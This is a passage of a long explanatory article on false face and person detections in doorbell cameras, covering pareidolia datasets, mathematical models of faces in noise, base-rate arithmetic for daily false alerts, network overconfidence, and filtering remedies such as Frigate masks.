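| SSH | 72.5% | 69.5% | 3.0 |
| S3FD | 76.1% | 72.5% | 3.6 |
| HR-ER | 76.7% | 74.2% | 2.5 |

SSH, S3FD and HR-ER all used some form of hard-negative mining and lost less than Faster R-CNN, for which Nada and colleagues mention no such mining. But the detectors also differ in other ways, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of mining.

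Nada and colleagues describe the drop as drastic, which seems strong for two to four points when the distractors more than doubled the number of images. But AP is a poor measure of the number of false alarms, because it falls only when a false face scores higher than some of the real ones. If a detector detected a false face in every distractor image, scored each one 0.3, and scored every real face higher, its AP would not change. A camera with a threshold of 0.2 would report all of those false faces.

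The test also depends on what its makers counted as a face. Detecting a dog's face is an error on this benchmark, although the owner of a pet camera might want a detector to find one.

Liu and colleagues built a similar test for general object detectors. They searched ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, for pictures that contained nothing from COCO's 80 categories but in which a strong detector reported an object with a score above 0.3. They checked these by hand, kept 3,772, and added them to COCO's 5,000 validation pictures. The AP of YOLOv9-E, a recent version of the YOLO family, fell from 72.8% to 65.7%. Every other detector they tested lost between 2.8 and 7.8 points. The added pictures are harder than a random sample because Liu and colleagues chose ones that had already produced false detections.

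Many of the false reports had high scores. YOLOv9-E fell from 55.6% to 50.2% on a stricter form of AP that requires more exact boxes. When Liu and colleagues left out the false boxes that scored above 0.3, its AP rose back to 54.5%. Most of the loss therefore came from false boxes that a threshold of 0.3 would let through.

*Watchlist Challenge* (2024), a competition in face detection and recognition, uses a more useful measure of how often a camera will be wrong. It divides the number of false detections above the threshold by the number of images and plots the result against the share of real faces found. One can plot Viola and Jones's results the same way.

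### Teaching a detector to see faces in things

Distractor tests measure a detector's errors but not whether the objects that cause them look like faces to people. Hamilton and colleagues instead collected pictures in which people do see faces, and changed a detector's training to find out what would make it report those faces.

Researchers built Faces in Things by searching LAION-5B, a collection of billions of captioned web images, for phrases such as "pareidolia" and "accidental faces". One annotator drew a box around each illusory face and answered questions about it, including how hard it was to spot and what it most resembled. The researchers then checked the annotations. About a quarter of the faces looked most like a human and a little over a fifth like an animal. Most of the rest resembled cartoon characters, robots or aliens. They used 70% of the images for training and 30% for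 testing.

They tested RetinaFace with two versions of its backbone, the part of the network that computes features: MobileNet, which is small enough for a phone, and the larger ResNet50. They then fine-tuned each model, continuing its training for ten passes through new data. They replaced 90% of the usual WIDER FACE pictures with pictures from the collection under test and kept the other 10% so that the model would not forget human faces. To check whether further training by itself made a difference, they also fine-tuned a control group on WIDER FACE pictures alone.

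The table gives average precision on the illusory faces.

| Fine-tuning data | MobileNet | ResNet50 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.9% | 2.8% |
| More human faces (control) | 9.8% | 3.6% |
| Animal faces | 16.7% | 15.4% |
| Illusory faces | 33.9% | 27.1% |
| Illusory and animal faces | 36.4% | 31.7% |

The animal faces came from AnimalWeb, which contains 22,451 faces of 334 species. Using them helped more than any other change that didn't involve illusory faces. Blurring the human faces, adding fog or noise, or filtering the pictures so that mainly the edges remained helped slightly, and most other distortions did not help.

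Hamilton and colleagues write that training on animal faces roughly doubled the detection of illusory faces and closed about half of the gap to a model trained on illusory faces. The first figure fits their MobileNet result, and the second fits their ResNet50 result. With MobileNet, average precision rose from 9.8% to 16.7%, a factor of 1.7, which closed 29% of the gap between the control and the model trained on illusory faces. With ResNet50, average precision rose by a factor of more than four, which closed 50% of the gap.

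They infer that human pareidolia may come partly from an evolutionary need to notice animals. A visual system that has to recognise the faces of both predators and prey must accept a wide range of shapes as faces, and some objects will fall within that range. They add that rhesus monkeys also look longer at illusory faces, and that the human brain responds to such faces very quickly, as it would have to with a predator.

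The experiment shows that training on animal faces can make a detector more likely to find illusory faces, but not that animal faces had this effect in human evolution. Hamilton and colleagues did not try other varied collections, such as cartoons or masks, which might have worked equally well. The animal pictures may also have helped because of how they were framed. WIDER FACE contains many crowds and tiny faces, whereas animal portraits and web pictures of illusory faces probably tend to show one large face near the middle. Further training on WIDER FACE would not control for that difference.

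A plot of the network's features gives some independent support, since it shows animal and illusory faces close together and apart from human faces. But this network had been fine-tuned on both animals and illusory faces, which may have helped bring them together.

The low scores in the top two rows matter more for cameras. Hamilton and colleagues report that models trained only on human faces rarely detected faces in these images, and relaxing the threshold did not change this much. In the test by Chen and colleagues, RetinaFace accepted about 1% of the illusory faces, and only 2.5% of those that people saw as human-like.

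A face detector finds no face in nearly all of these pictures, although people see faces in them. Jin and colleagues' detector, meanwhile, mistook hands, ears and chests for faces. A detector's false positives depend on where its training set the boundary between faces and other objects, so they are not simply a machine version of human pareidolia.

### The cost of a broader notion of a face

A developer could try to move the boundary by training on a wider range of faces. This should help the detector recognize visitors in masks, odd lighting or unusual poses, but it also widens the range of objects that pass for faces. For a doorbell, the fine-tuning on illusory faces is the extreme case, because it trains the detector to raise false alarms.

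AP penalises a model that reports faces all over a picture, so the model trained on animals had not simply started seeing faces everywhere. But Hamilton and colleagues did not count how many false faces it reported in ordinary photographs without faces. Their only test on face-free images used the random noise with which they checked their mathematical models of pareidolia.

*PetFace* (2024) shows the drawback in practice. To build a large collection of animal faces, it used AnyFace, a detector trained on human, animal and cartoon faces. The abstract of *AnyFace* reports decent results even on animals and characters that were not in its training set, but *PetFace* had to remove images in which the supposed animal face was a toy, a person or a random pattern in the background. About 70% of the images, or 1,012,934, were kept. The other 30% also includes pictures with several animals and faces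 at the wrong angle, so it is not a false positive rate.

Jin and colleagues came closest to measuring how training data affect both false positives and missed faces. On FDDB, another collection of labelled faces, adding hard negatives reduced the number of false positives, and adding faces the detector had missed increased the share of real faces found. Neither consistently improved the overall result. In individual pictures, they saw hard negatives cause the detector to miss people and the added faces cause new false positives. Using both usually gave a better balance.

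Broader training does not necessarily make a detector worse overall. Nada and colleagues fine-tuned detectors on WIDER FACE images with artificial rain, snow, blur, lighting changes and lens dirt. AP on their benchmark, including all the distractors, rose from 52.1% to 54.1% for Faster R-CNN, from 69.5% to 73.1% for SSH and from 74.2% to 76.2% for HR-ER. The altered images showed human faces in a wider range of conditions but added no new kinds of face, which may be why the gain outweighed any extra false positives.

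Developers can also train a detector on more kinds of face and teach it to tell them apart. *AnyFace++* (Rakhimzhanova, Kuzdeuov and Varol, 2024) describes a successor to AnyFace with separate outputs for human, animal and cartoon faces. A camera with such a detector could find a dog's face without announcing a visitor, and could perhaps ignore the Batman on a T-shirt by classifying it as a cartoon. An electrical outlet fits none of the three categories, so the detector must still give it a low score in all three to reject it.

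Hamilton and colleagues suggest that the Faces in Things dataset might also help to reduce false positives from illusory faces, though they did not try this. A developer could label the images as non-faces and use them as hard negatives. A detector trained on human faces already ignores most of these images, so a doorbell camera would probably gain much less from them than from a few thousand pictures of wheels, flower pots and porches at night.

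## Which random patterns look most like faces

Training determines how closely a pattern must resemble a face before a detector accepts it. How often random patterns come that close also depends on the kind of pattern, since people see faces in some stains and clouds but not in every textured surface. Hamilton and colleagues tried to explain this with two simple mathematical models, which both predict that random patterns look most like faces when they have a medium amount of detail.

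### Matching a template

The first model builds a random picture by adding up fixed components, such as waves of light and dark. Coarse waves can produce a dark band at eye level, and fine ones something like eyelashes. The amount of each component varies at random around zero, following a normal distribution with variance σ². A face template has a target amount a for each component, and the detector tolerates deviations from the target with variance γ². The likelihood of a match on one component is then

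P(a) = 1/√(2π(σ² + γ²)) × e^(−a² / (2(σ² + γ²)))

This is a probability density, so it is useful for comparing patterns but doesn't give the actual chance of seeing a face.

To find the best variance, write v for σ² + γ². The logarithm of P(a) is −½ log(2πv) − a²/(2v), and its slope as v changes is −1/(2v) + a²/(2v²). The slope is positive for small v, negative for large v, and zero when v = a², so the likelihood is highest when

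σ² + γ² = a²

A component rarely lands near its target if it varies too little to reach it or so much that its values are widely spread. With a target of 2 and a tolerance variance of 1, the likelihood is highest, at 0.121, when σ² is 3. It falls to 0.054 with no variation and to 0.039 with a variance of 100. If the tolerance is at least as large as the target, any variation makes a match less likely, because a blank picture is already close enough.

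The likelihoods of the separate components multiply. Hamilton and colleagues used a template in which the nth component's target is proportional to 1/n, so finer components have smaller targets. A blank picture is far from the large, coarse targets, so adding coarse components to the random pattern helps, but it is already close to the small, fine targets, so adding fine components mostly adds chances of missing them.

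The table illustrates this with invented numbers. The targets are 4/n, the tolerance variance is 1, and each component of the random pattern has a variance of 4.

| Components in the random pattern | Target of the last one added | Likelihood of a match, compared with a blank picture |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 1 |
| 1 | 4 | 269 |
| 2 | 2 | 596 |
| 3 | 1.33 | 543 |
| 4 | 1 | 362 |
| 6 | 0.67 | 112 |

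Random patterns are most likely to look like faces when they have two components. Hamilton and colleagues found that a stricter detector lowers the peak likelihood and shifts it to patterns with more components. The model also predicts that an illusory face should match a real one in its coarse structure but differ in its details. An electrical outlet, for example, has dark spots in roughly the right places but nothing resembling an eyelid.

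### Finding the right parts in the right places

Comparing a picture with one template is a crude way to detect a face, so the second model checks for parts instead. It divides a face into M regions, each of which must contain its own feature, such as an eye on the left or a mouth at the bottom. Features of every kind are scattered at random, with an average of λ of each kind per region. The number of features of one kind in a region then follows a Poisson distribution, so the probability of exactly n is λⁿe^(−λ)/n!.

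A region passes if it contains its own feature exactly once, which has probability λe^(−λ), and none of the M − 1 wrong kinds, which has probability e^(−(M−1)λ). Multiplying these gives λe^(−Mλ) for one region. The probability for all M regions is therefore

P = λ^M × e^(−M²λ)

Hamilton and colleagues leave the factor e^(−λ) for the right feature out of their general formula, but include it in their example with four parts.

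The logarithm of P is M log λ − M²λ. Its slope, M/λ − M², is zero at λ = 1/M, the rate at which each region contains one feature on average, counting all kinds. For two eyes, a nose and a mouth, M is 4 and P is λ⁴e^(−16λ).

| Features of each kind per region (λ) | Probability of a face | Roughly |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.0000028 | 1 in 360,000 |
| 0.25 | 0.000072 | 1 in 14,000 |
| 1 | 0.00000011 | 1 in 9 million |

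These probabilities apply to a single position. A detector that examined 100,000 positions in each picture would find an average of about seven such patterns per picture at λ = 0.25, but only about one in every 90 pictures at λ = 1.

The number of required parts matters even more than λ. With only two eyes and a mouth, the highest probability is about 1 in 540, which is 26 times the highest probability with four parts. This may be one reason so many objects with two holes and a slot look like faces.

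The model probably exaggerates how quickly added detail makes a pattern less face-like. It rejects any pattern with even one extra feature, whereas a detector such as RetinaFace adds up evidence for and against a face and can accept one with an unusual feature.

### Counting faces in noise

To test for the peak, Hamilton and colleagues asked 14 people to count faces in pictures of random noise, filtered so that mainly the coarser waves remained. They used nine filter widths, each twice the previous one, and wider filters let through more fine detail. Each person saw ten pictures per width, three times each and in random order, and reported between zero and nine faces each time. The researchers asked them to count any human or animal face and told them there were no correct answers.

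People reported the most faces at a filter width of 16, which should correspond to patterns that repeat up to roughly 16 times across the picture. Everyone's count peaked at or near this width, even for a participant who had trouble recognising faces and reported fewer than most. Two groups of seven saw different sets of pictures, and their counts did not differ significantly, so the peak did not come from a few pictures that happened to look like faces. People also kept spending time on the finest patterns, which suggests that they had not given up on finding faces in them.

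The peak might instead reflect the limits of eyesight, because people are less sensitive to very fine detail. Hamilton and colleagues checked this by showing the pictures at half size to two more people. Their results followed a similar trend, but two people are a small sample for ruling out such a basic explanation.

Neither model accounts for the size of the faces. A quarter of a picture filtered at width 32 has the same kind of pattern as a whole picture filtered at width 16, but at half the scale. Someone who saw faces equally well at every size should therefore count more of them as the pattern gets finer. The drop suggests that people looked mainly for faces that filled much of the picture, or had trouble seeing small ones.

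Hamilton and colleagues ran their fine-tuned versions of RetinaFace on 5,000 noise pictures and counted every detection with a confidence score above 10%. The detectors found the most faces at medium complexity, as did the older Viola-Jones detector in a separate test. A camera with a much higher threshold might report none of these faces. The results support the general idea of a peak, but they can't show which model is right, because both predict one. The template model also matches the human counts after fitting, which is weaker evidence than predicting the peak's position in advance.

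Inkblots provide some independent evidence that too much detail makes it harder to see images in a pattern. Taylor, Martin and colleagues (2017), in *Seeing shapes in seemingly random spatial patterns*, measured the fractal dimension of the edges of Rorschach's five black inkblots, which is 1 for a smooth line and approaches 2 as fine structure fills more of the space. The blots ranged from 1.11 to 1.23, and people had reported fewer different images in those with higher values. Two older collections of responses, one from 1,050 young people, showed the same trend. Five blots are a small sample and the responses weren't limited to faces, but Taylor and colleagues cite an earlier experiment with computer-generated fractals that also found more recognisable shapes at low values.

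A newer experiment found no such drop. In *Image type reveals evolutionarily shaped perceptual and conceptual mechanisms of pareidolia*, Göbel, Camenzind and colleagues (2026) gave 81 people five minutes with each picture and asked them to draw everything they could see. People drew about as many images from white noise, in which every pixel is random, as from photographs of natural scenes, with a median of nine per picture. Nearly 40% were animals, and human faces were a separate, smaller category. White noise contains coarse patterns as well as fine ones, so people who have plenty of time and are invited to use their imagination may learn to ignore the fine grain. The peak may therefore apply mainly to quick judgements about faces, which are closer to what a detector does.

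### Blurred, infrared and compressed video

Blur and compression remove fine detail from a doorbell's video, while electronic noise in low light adds it. If a hedge or gravel drive behaved like filtered noise, slight blur might move it towards the peak and produce more false faces. Heavy blur might move it past the peak, and sensor noise might move it away again. This is inference, since Hamilton and colleagues did not test camera footage and a driveway is not a random pattern.

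In *Survey of Face Detection on Low-quality Images*, Zhou, Liu and Huang (2018) tested four face detectors on blurred and noisy versions of 2,845 photographs containing 5,171 faces. With the number of false positives fixed for each detector, blur and noise both reduced the share of real faces the detectors found. With the strongest noise, none of them found any faces, although people could still make some out. Heavy noise therefore seems to stop detectors from reporting faces, rather than making them report faces everywhere.

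The effect of blur on false faces is harder to work out from this test. When the number of false positives is fixed, a detector can find fewer real faces because those faces score lower, other objects score higher, or both. Darkening the photographs and reducing their contrast did less harm, which Zhou and colleagues attributed to the software normalising the brightness. A real night picture would also have noise, according to the list of image faults in *Robustness Disparities in Commercial Face Detection* (2021).

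The closest test to a doorbell's person detection comes from O'Byrne, Sugrue and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Video Compression on the Performance of Object Detection Systems*. They compressed 50 surveillance videos, some of them filmed at night or in near-infrared light, to five levels and ran a version of YOLOv5 trained to find people, bikes and vehicles. They scored it by F1, which combines precision and recall:

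F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

| Compression | Average data rate (megabits per second) | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Lightest | 2.32 | 0.89 |
| Light | 0.63 | 0.90 |
| Moderate | 0.34 | 0.89 |
| Heavy | 0.19 | 0.84 |
| Heaviest | 0.12 | 0.76 |

Moderate compression did almost no harm. O'Byrne and colleagues suggest that the slight improvement at the second level may come from the removal of noise. Heavy compression hurt detection most in dark or unevenly lit scenes and for small or fast-moving objects. The researchers describe only missed objects and do not count false positives separately.

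Infrared light may also change which objects a detector misidentifies. *Detection Fire in Camera RGB-NIR* (2025) reports that fire detectors using near-infrared night images mistake street lamps, vehicle lights and reflections for flames. It is less clear whether a face detector would mistake two bright reflectors for eyes, because the Viola-Jones detector, for example, relies on eyes being darker than cheeks.

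Detectors do not always do worse on night pictures. *ShadowWolf* (2025) tested a wolf detector on wildlife camera pictures and found lower precision and recall in daytime pictures than in the whole collection. The infrared lamp reached only 15 metres, so distant wolves, which are hard to detect, may have been invisible at night and missing from the test.

None of these studies counts false faces in night video. Their clearest finding is that poor images make detectors miss real people and faces. It is still unknown whether moderate blur also causes false detections.

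### Patterns that come from the network itself

In Hamilton and colleagues' experiment, each noise picture had its own accidental arrangement, which people or detectors might mistake for a face. But Lin, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Modern Self-Supervised Vision Transformers Are Pareidolic*, found that two newer networks, DINOv2 and DINOv3, respond to noise with much the same pattern every time. These vision transformers, which learn from unlabelled pictures, cut a picture into small square patches and compute a list of numbers, or features, for each.

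Lin and colleagues gave the networks white noise and looked for the main ways their features varied from patch to patch. Neighbouring patches of white noise are unrelated, so any smooth variation in the features must come from the network. DINOv3 produced smooth waves across the picture, and DINOv2 produced patterns aligned with the grid of patches. The original DINO produced only a faint gradient from top to bottom.

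They then used eight noise pictures to measure how much of each model's response stayed the same across pictures, with 1 meaning an identical response to every picture. The share was 0.20 to 0.24 for versions of DINO, 0.65 to 0.78 for DINOv2 and 0.95 to 0.96 for DINOv3.

These patterns are waves and grids, not faces, and Lin and colleagues call them pareidolia "of another kind". They compare this to the way people's expectations can outweigh weak evidence. But a person who sees a face in a cloud is responding to features of that cloud, whereas DINOv3 responds almost the same way to any noise.

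The patterns can still cause false detections. Lin and colleagues applied TokenCut, a method that finds objects by grouping patches with similar features, to 50 new noise pictures. With the medium-sized DINOv2, it drew the same box in the top left corner of 46 of them. With DINOv3, the box was identical in all 50 and covered about half the picture. Weakening the patterns raised the share of ordinary photographs in which TokenCut located an object from 47.7% to 65.4% with DINOv2 and from 42.5% to 68.1% with DINOv3.

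Lin and colleagues traced the patterns to a patch-level loss, which trains the network to predict the features of hidden patches from the visible ones. This teaches it to expect certain content even where it has no evidence. DINO uses only an image-level loss, which trains the network to produce matching summaries for different crops of the same picture. Across 24 networks, the repeated share ranged from 0.48 to 0.96 for those trained with a patch-level loss and from 0.08 to 0.24 for the others.

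Those networks differed in other ways too, so Lin and colleagues trained two small networks from scratch on the same data, with the patch-level loss as the only difference. The network with this loss developed strong patterns in its last layer within ten passes through the data, while the other network's patterns stayed much weaker. Removing the loss from a trained network also weakened its patterns, which is convincing evidence that the loss causes them.

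The effect on a face detector would probably be smaller than on TokenCut, which compares the features directly, without any training. When Lin and colleagues trained an output layer on DINOv3's features to label each part of a photograph, the layer scored 51.7% with or without the correction. A detector with a trained output layer may therefore learn to compensate for the patterns.

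## How small error rates become daily false alerts

A detector that is wrong in one frame in a thousand may still send its owner false alerts every day, because a doorbell camera analyses thousands of frames a day and few of them show a visitor. The example below uses invented numbers to show how the errors add up.

### A camera with 300 events a day

Suppose the camera's trigger, such as a heat sensor, starts 300 events a day, and a visitor's face is visible in 15 of them. If the camera detects 95% of these faces, it sends about 14 correct alerts.

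The software analyses 50 frames per event and sends an alert if it finds a face in any of them. In a frame without a face, it reports one 0.1% of the time. Suppose also that the errors are independent, so an error in one frame doesn't make an error in the next any more likely. The chance of at least one error in 50 frames is then

1 − 0.999⁵⁰ ≈ 0.049

About 4.9% of the 285 events without a face therefore cause a false alert, or about 14 a day. These are half of the 28 alerts the camera sends each day.

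This happens because the base rate is low: only 5% of the events show a face. If b is the base rate, r the share of faces detected and f the share of other events that cause an alert, then

share of alerts that are correct = b × r / (b × r + (1 − b) × f)

The table applies this to the same camera at three different doors.

| Events with a face, out of 300 | Correct alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are false |
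|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.9 | 14.5 | 84% |
| 15 | 14.3 | 13.9 | 49% |
| 60 | 57.0 | 11.7 | 17% |

The owner with the fewest visitors would probably think the camera was much worse, although the software is identical. Ben-Meshulam, the Nest engineer, told Grippi that because doorsteps are mostly quiet, owners may occasionally get alerts when nothing has happened. He seems to have meant mainly that developers have too few examples of activity for training, but the low base rate would lead to false alerts even with plenty of examples.

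An obvious remedy is to require a face in at least two frames. The chance of two or more errors in an event is

1 − 0.999⁵⁰ − 50 × 0.001 × 0.999⁴⁹ ≈ 0.0012

where the last term removes the events with exactly one error. The rate falls from 4.9% to about 0.12%, or one false alert every three days. A visitor whose face appears in only one frame would now go unreported, but most visitors stay longer than that.

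### Errors that repeat in every frame

The two-frame rule works so well only because the example assumes that errors are independent. But a detector that mistakes a motionless flower pot for a face once will probably do so again. If small changes in light cause this mistake in only 10% of frames, the pot still passes the two-frame rule in 97% of events.

Frigate, the open-source camera program, uses a more elaborate version of the rule. According to Frigate's *Filters* page, the program changes any score below a minimum to zero, then takes the median of the scores an object has received so far. It accepts the object only when this median reaches a threshold. Suppose the minimum is 0.6 and the threshold is 0.85. A moving shadow that scores 0.3, 0.95 and 0.2 as a person has a median of zero, so Frigate ignores it. A pot that scores 0.88 every time is above the threshold, so Frigate accepts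 it as a person.

When errors repeat on the same camera, the average error rate can also be a poor guide to how many false alerts an owner will get. Among 1,000 cameras like the one above, one might face a pot that its detector reports as a face in every frame, while the other 999 never make a mistake. The average error rate would still be 0.1% per frame, but all the false alerts would come from one camera.

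| | Independent errors at every camera | One pot at one camera |
|---|---|---|
| False alerts a day, if one frame is enough | 13,900 | 285 |
| False alerts a day, if two frames are required | 340 | 285 |
| Cameras affected | All | 1 |

The pot causes far fewer false alerts in total, but they all go to one owner, who gets 20 of them for every correct one. Requiring a detection in two frames does not reduce them. A detector can therefore do very well in a test with thousands of different pictures and still be useless at a particular door. RetinaFace detects almost no illusory faces, but an owner with one of the exceptions on the porch can still get repeated false alerts.

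### What a higher threshold costs

Another remedy is a higher threshold. Suppose it cuts the error rate in the original example from 0.1% to 0.02% per frame and the share of faces detected from 95% to 80%. False alerts fall from 14 a day to about 3, but the camera misses 3 visitors a day instead of fewer than one.

*MissingBench-Verified* (2026) measured a similar trade-off with OWLv2, a detector that searches for whatever object the user names. The test used pictures of objects and edited versions with an essential part removed. At its default threshold, OWLv2 found the part in 47% of the originals and correctly reported nothing in 84% of the edited pictures. At a lower threshold, it found the part in about 80% of the originals but correctly reported nothing in only 42% of the edited pictures. The dataset is small and its pictures are deliberately difficult, so a camera would not have these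 exact rates.

Some owners describe both sides of this trade-off. In the forum thread *Wired video doorbell False alerts*, a eufy owner whose doorbell kept mistaking a bench for a human had turned the sensitivity all the way down. The alerts continued, and the owner worried that the doorbell would now miss real visitors. Another owner, in *Unlock the power of eufy Doorbell*, complained of constant notifications that mistook the hubcaps of parked cars for humans. The owner wrote that changing the zones and sensitivity stopped relevant notifications too, and that someone stole the family's car in front of the doorbell without triggering an alert. A sensitivity setting may control the motion trigger rather than the detector's threshold, but the owner gets no alert if either one misses a visitor.

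### Why a high score can be weak evidence

A score threshold can separate false faces from real ones only if the false ones score lower, and training doesn't ensure this for objects unlike the training examples.

There is a mathematical reason to expect confident errors. Many neural networks use a function called ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved that ReLU classifiers become almost completely confident about nearly any input moved far enough from the training data.

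The proof uses the fact that such a network divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions and computes each class score with a linear formula within each region. Multiplying every value in an input by a growing number α eventually moves the input into a region that it never leaves. From there, the gap between the highest class score and the others grows steadily with α, and softmax converts this gap into a confidence that approaches 1.

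Suppose there are two classes and the gap z is 0.5 × α. The face score, 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ), is then 0.73 when α is 2, 0.993 when α is 10 and 0.99995 when α is 20. Raising α increases all the input's values in proportion, which adds no evidence for the winning class.

The theorem doesn't directly explain a doorbell camera's false face detection, because the winning class could be "not face". Hein and colleagues also point out that pixel values have a maximum, so a picture can't move arbitrarily far from the training data. To test pictures within the valid range, they scaled up random noise until the networks classified it with high confidence, then brought the values back into that range. Normally trained networks still classified at least 98.7% of these pictures with more than 95% confidence.

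Their tests with ordinary pictures are closer to what a doorbell camera faces. They trained one network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories such as cats and lorries. Its average confidence was 95% on new photographs from these categories and 80% on pictures of house numbers, which belong to none of them. Confidence spread evenly over the ten categories would have been 10%. A confidence threshold low enough to accept 95% of the CIFAR-10 photographs would also have accepted 78% of the house numbers.

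Hein and colleagues then trained the network to spread its confidence evenly across classes when shown noise, including noise altered to be as misleading as possible. This cut its average confidence on house numbers to 26% without making it worse at its original task. But its confidence was still 76% on CIFAR-100, whose photographs look more like those in CIFAR-10. A flower pot on a porch is probably more like the CIFAR-100 photographs, because the detector learned to find visitors in similar scenes.

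Another approach is to add an extra class to the network's usual ones. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) proved that the network will choose a suitably designed extra class when an input is far enough from the training data. This also offers no guarantee for an unfamiliar object that is not very far from the training data.

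The background behind an object can contribute to false alerts. *Local Background Features Matter in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) argues that a classifier that relies on backgrounds during training may respond strongly to an unfamiliar object in front of a similar background. It proposes further training to reduce the network's response to background features.

Recent work has also found overconfidence in object detectors. In *Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Detection in Real-time Object Detection*, Wu, He and colleagues (2025) studied three types of detector, including YOLO, on pictures of objects outside their training categories. They then trained the detectors further on objects that resembled the familiar categories but were labelled as background, a form of hard-negative training. This reduced false detections by 91% in a YOLO model trained on road scenes.

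Some of the errors counted in earlier tests were correct detections. Wu and colleagues found that up to 13% of the objects in the supposedly unfamiliar test pictures belonged to the detectors' categories. If a detector correctly found a car in such a picture, the test counted it as a false positive.

Detectors adapted to new objects can still have this problem. *A Closer Look at Cross-Domain Few-Shot Object Detection* (2026) examined detectors that had learned new categories from a few examples each. Every training method it tested lost accuracy when the test also included pictures without the target objects, because the detectors were overconfident on those pictures. The best combination of methods reduced the loss but did not eliminate it.

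One blogger's experiment suggests that the score is also a poor guide to how much an object looks like a face. In *Hunting Facial Pareidolias With Deep Learning*, valillon ran S3FD, one of the detectors Nada and colleagues tested, on about 25,000 photographs and looked at detections that scored above 0.5. These included many false positives, some of them striking illusory faces, but a higher score did not mean a more striking face. This was one person's judgement, without a control group.

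### What owners and makers report

Owners' complaints are consistent with a fixed object causing the same error repeatedly. In the opening post of *Please Make it STOP!* (2020), a eufy doorbell reported a flower pot as a human face. After the owner turned the pot around, the doorbell began reporting a car wheel as a human, and the owner woke up to more than 75 notifications. In *Eufy Doorbell Battery powered False Human Alerts*, one owner listed six things on the porch, as well as car tyres, that the doorbell detected as faces. Another owner had false face alerts only at night, often around midnight. The owner with the bench also had trouble with a bush and counted 20 alerts in one night.

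Some night-time alerts may be caused by the camera's own switch to night vision. Owners in *False alarm when switching to night mode* describe a false alarm every evening when this happens. The switch changes the whole picture at once, which would set off a trigger based on pixel changes even though nothing has moved.

These posts are good evidence that such errors occur and can persist for months, but they don't show how common the errors are. People whose doorbells work well have little reason to post, and nobody knows how many doorbells the complaints represent. An owner in *More accurate human detection* reported dozens of false alerts for every real person, which is close to the ratio in the pot example. But that example's numbers are invented, and this owner's camera may well have been unusual.

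The posts also mix face alerts with person alerts. An owner in *My doorbell send me every day notification with my car wheel* had limited detection to "human face / head & shoulder" and still got alerts about wheels. Under that setting, the outline of a head and shoulders could be enough to trigger an alert. Some models don't offer face alerts. According to Consumer Reports' *10 Best Video Doorbell Cameras of 2026, Lab-Tested and Reviewed*, the eufy C31 has only basic person and motion detection. The base-rate calculation works the same way for person alerts, but uses the person detector's error rate.

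The eufy support page *Too Many False Detection for Battery Doorbell*, from December 2025, again lists car tyres and pillars as possible triggers, this time for models with a heat sensor. A tyre may still be warm after a drive, though eufy does not explain why it lists tyres. The company advises owners to set an activity zone, lower the sensitivity and choose "Human only" instead of "All Motions". "Human only" should stop alerts about a swaying branch, but not about a tyre that the software has labelled as human.

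Google's *Troubleshoot familiar face detection* page advises owners to point the camera away from pictures that it mistakes for real events. This may be possible in a living room, but a doorbell camera has to face visitors. The page also warns that a camera may count a person and their reflection in a mirror as two people.

### Measuring the rate independently

No published independent test appears to report how many false face or person alerts a consumer doorbell sends per day. Reviewers mostly test whether a doorbell detects people who are present. In *Video Doorbell Scoring*, the test procedure published by the review site LinkdHome, testers walk past or towards the doorbell at different times of day. The procedure counts missed events, delays and correct labels, but has no score for alerts sent when nobody is there.

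Research on camera-tampering alarms shows how such a measurement could work. *Clean-Reference Streaming Detection of Lens Occlusion and Photometric Transitions* (2026) tested several methods of detecting tampering, such as someone covering the lens, on public videos without any tampering and counted false alarms per hour. A simple comparison of brightness patterns produced 46.1 false alarms an hour on videos with difficulties such as bad weather and camera shake. The full method produced none in 9.09 hours.

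Even a perfect result like this is consistent with several false alarms a day. If false alarms occur at random at a rate of R per hour, the chance of seeing none in T hours is e^(−RT). This chance is 5% when R × T is about 3, so 9.09 hours without a false alarm rule out only rates above 0.33 an hour, or 7.9 a day, at 95% confidence.

By the same formula, a doorbell would have to go three days without a false alert to show that its rate at that door is below one a day. Longer testing at one door would reveal little about other doors, because errors caused by fixed objects depend on what is in view. If one home in 1,000 has an object that fools the detector, testers would need about 3,000 homes for a 95% chance of including at least one. That is too many for an ordinary product review, but the makers could probably do it, since they receive corrections from many customers.

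### Filtering out false alerts

The usual advice is to set activity zones, which work well against unwanted alerts about real people. In Homes & Gardens' *My Smart Doorbell Kept Annoying Me With False Alerts*, a writer with a eufy doorbell describes using them to stop alerts about dog walkers and couriers visiting the neighbours. Zones seem less reliable against false faces. The owner with the pot and the wheel had excluded the wheel from the zone and still got the alerts. An owner in the bench thread found that the snapshots often showed things well outside the zone.

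The *Masks* page in Frigate's documentation suggests one possible reason. It says a motion mask only prevents movement in the masked area from starting the analysis. If something moves elsewhere, the program examines a square region around the movement, with a margin, and can still detect an object in the masked part. A passing car could therefore cause an alert about a masked flower pot. In the forum thread *Frigate Detection False Positives*, Frigate reported a user's pot or shadow as a person, and the user had apparently used this kind of mask. Whether eufy's zones work the same way isn't public.

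Frigate has a better tool for a fixed object, the object filter mask. It discards any report of a person if the bottom centre of the box lies in an area the owner has marked. This removes the pot whatever its score, but it also removes a visitor whose feet are in the same place, so it suits a tree trunk or a roof better than a pot beside the front door.

A camera could also find such places automatically. MegaDetector's *postprocessing.repeat_detection_elimination* package does this for wildlife camera images, in which the detector may label the same branch or rock as an animal thousands of times. The program groups detections whose boxes almost coincide and flags any location with more than a set number of them. A person checks the flagged images before the program removes any detections, because a real animal may have stayed in one place.

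A doorbell that stored locations in this way could send one alert about the pot and then ignore it. In the example, this would cut 285 false alerts a day to perhaps one or two. It should also work for benches and statues, which other remedies handle badly. Visitors would still trigger an alert on arrival, even if they then stood motionless.

However, the memory can fail when the light changes. Frigate's *Avoiding stationary objects* page describes parked cars that the program loses at night and detects as new the next morning. A pot could cause a new alert every day for the same reason. A car wheel is harder to recognize as the same object, because the car comes back to a slightly different place each time.

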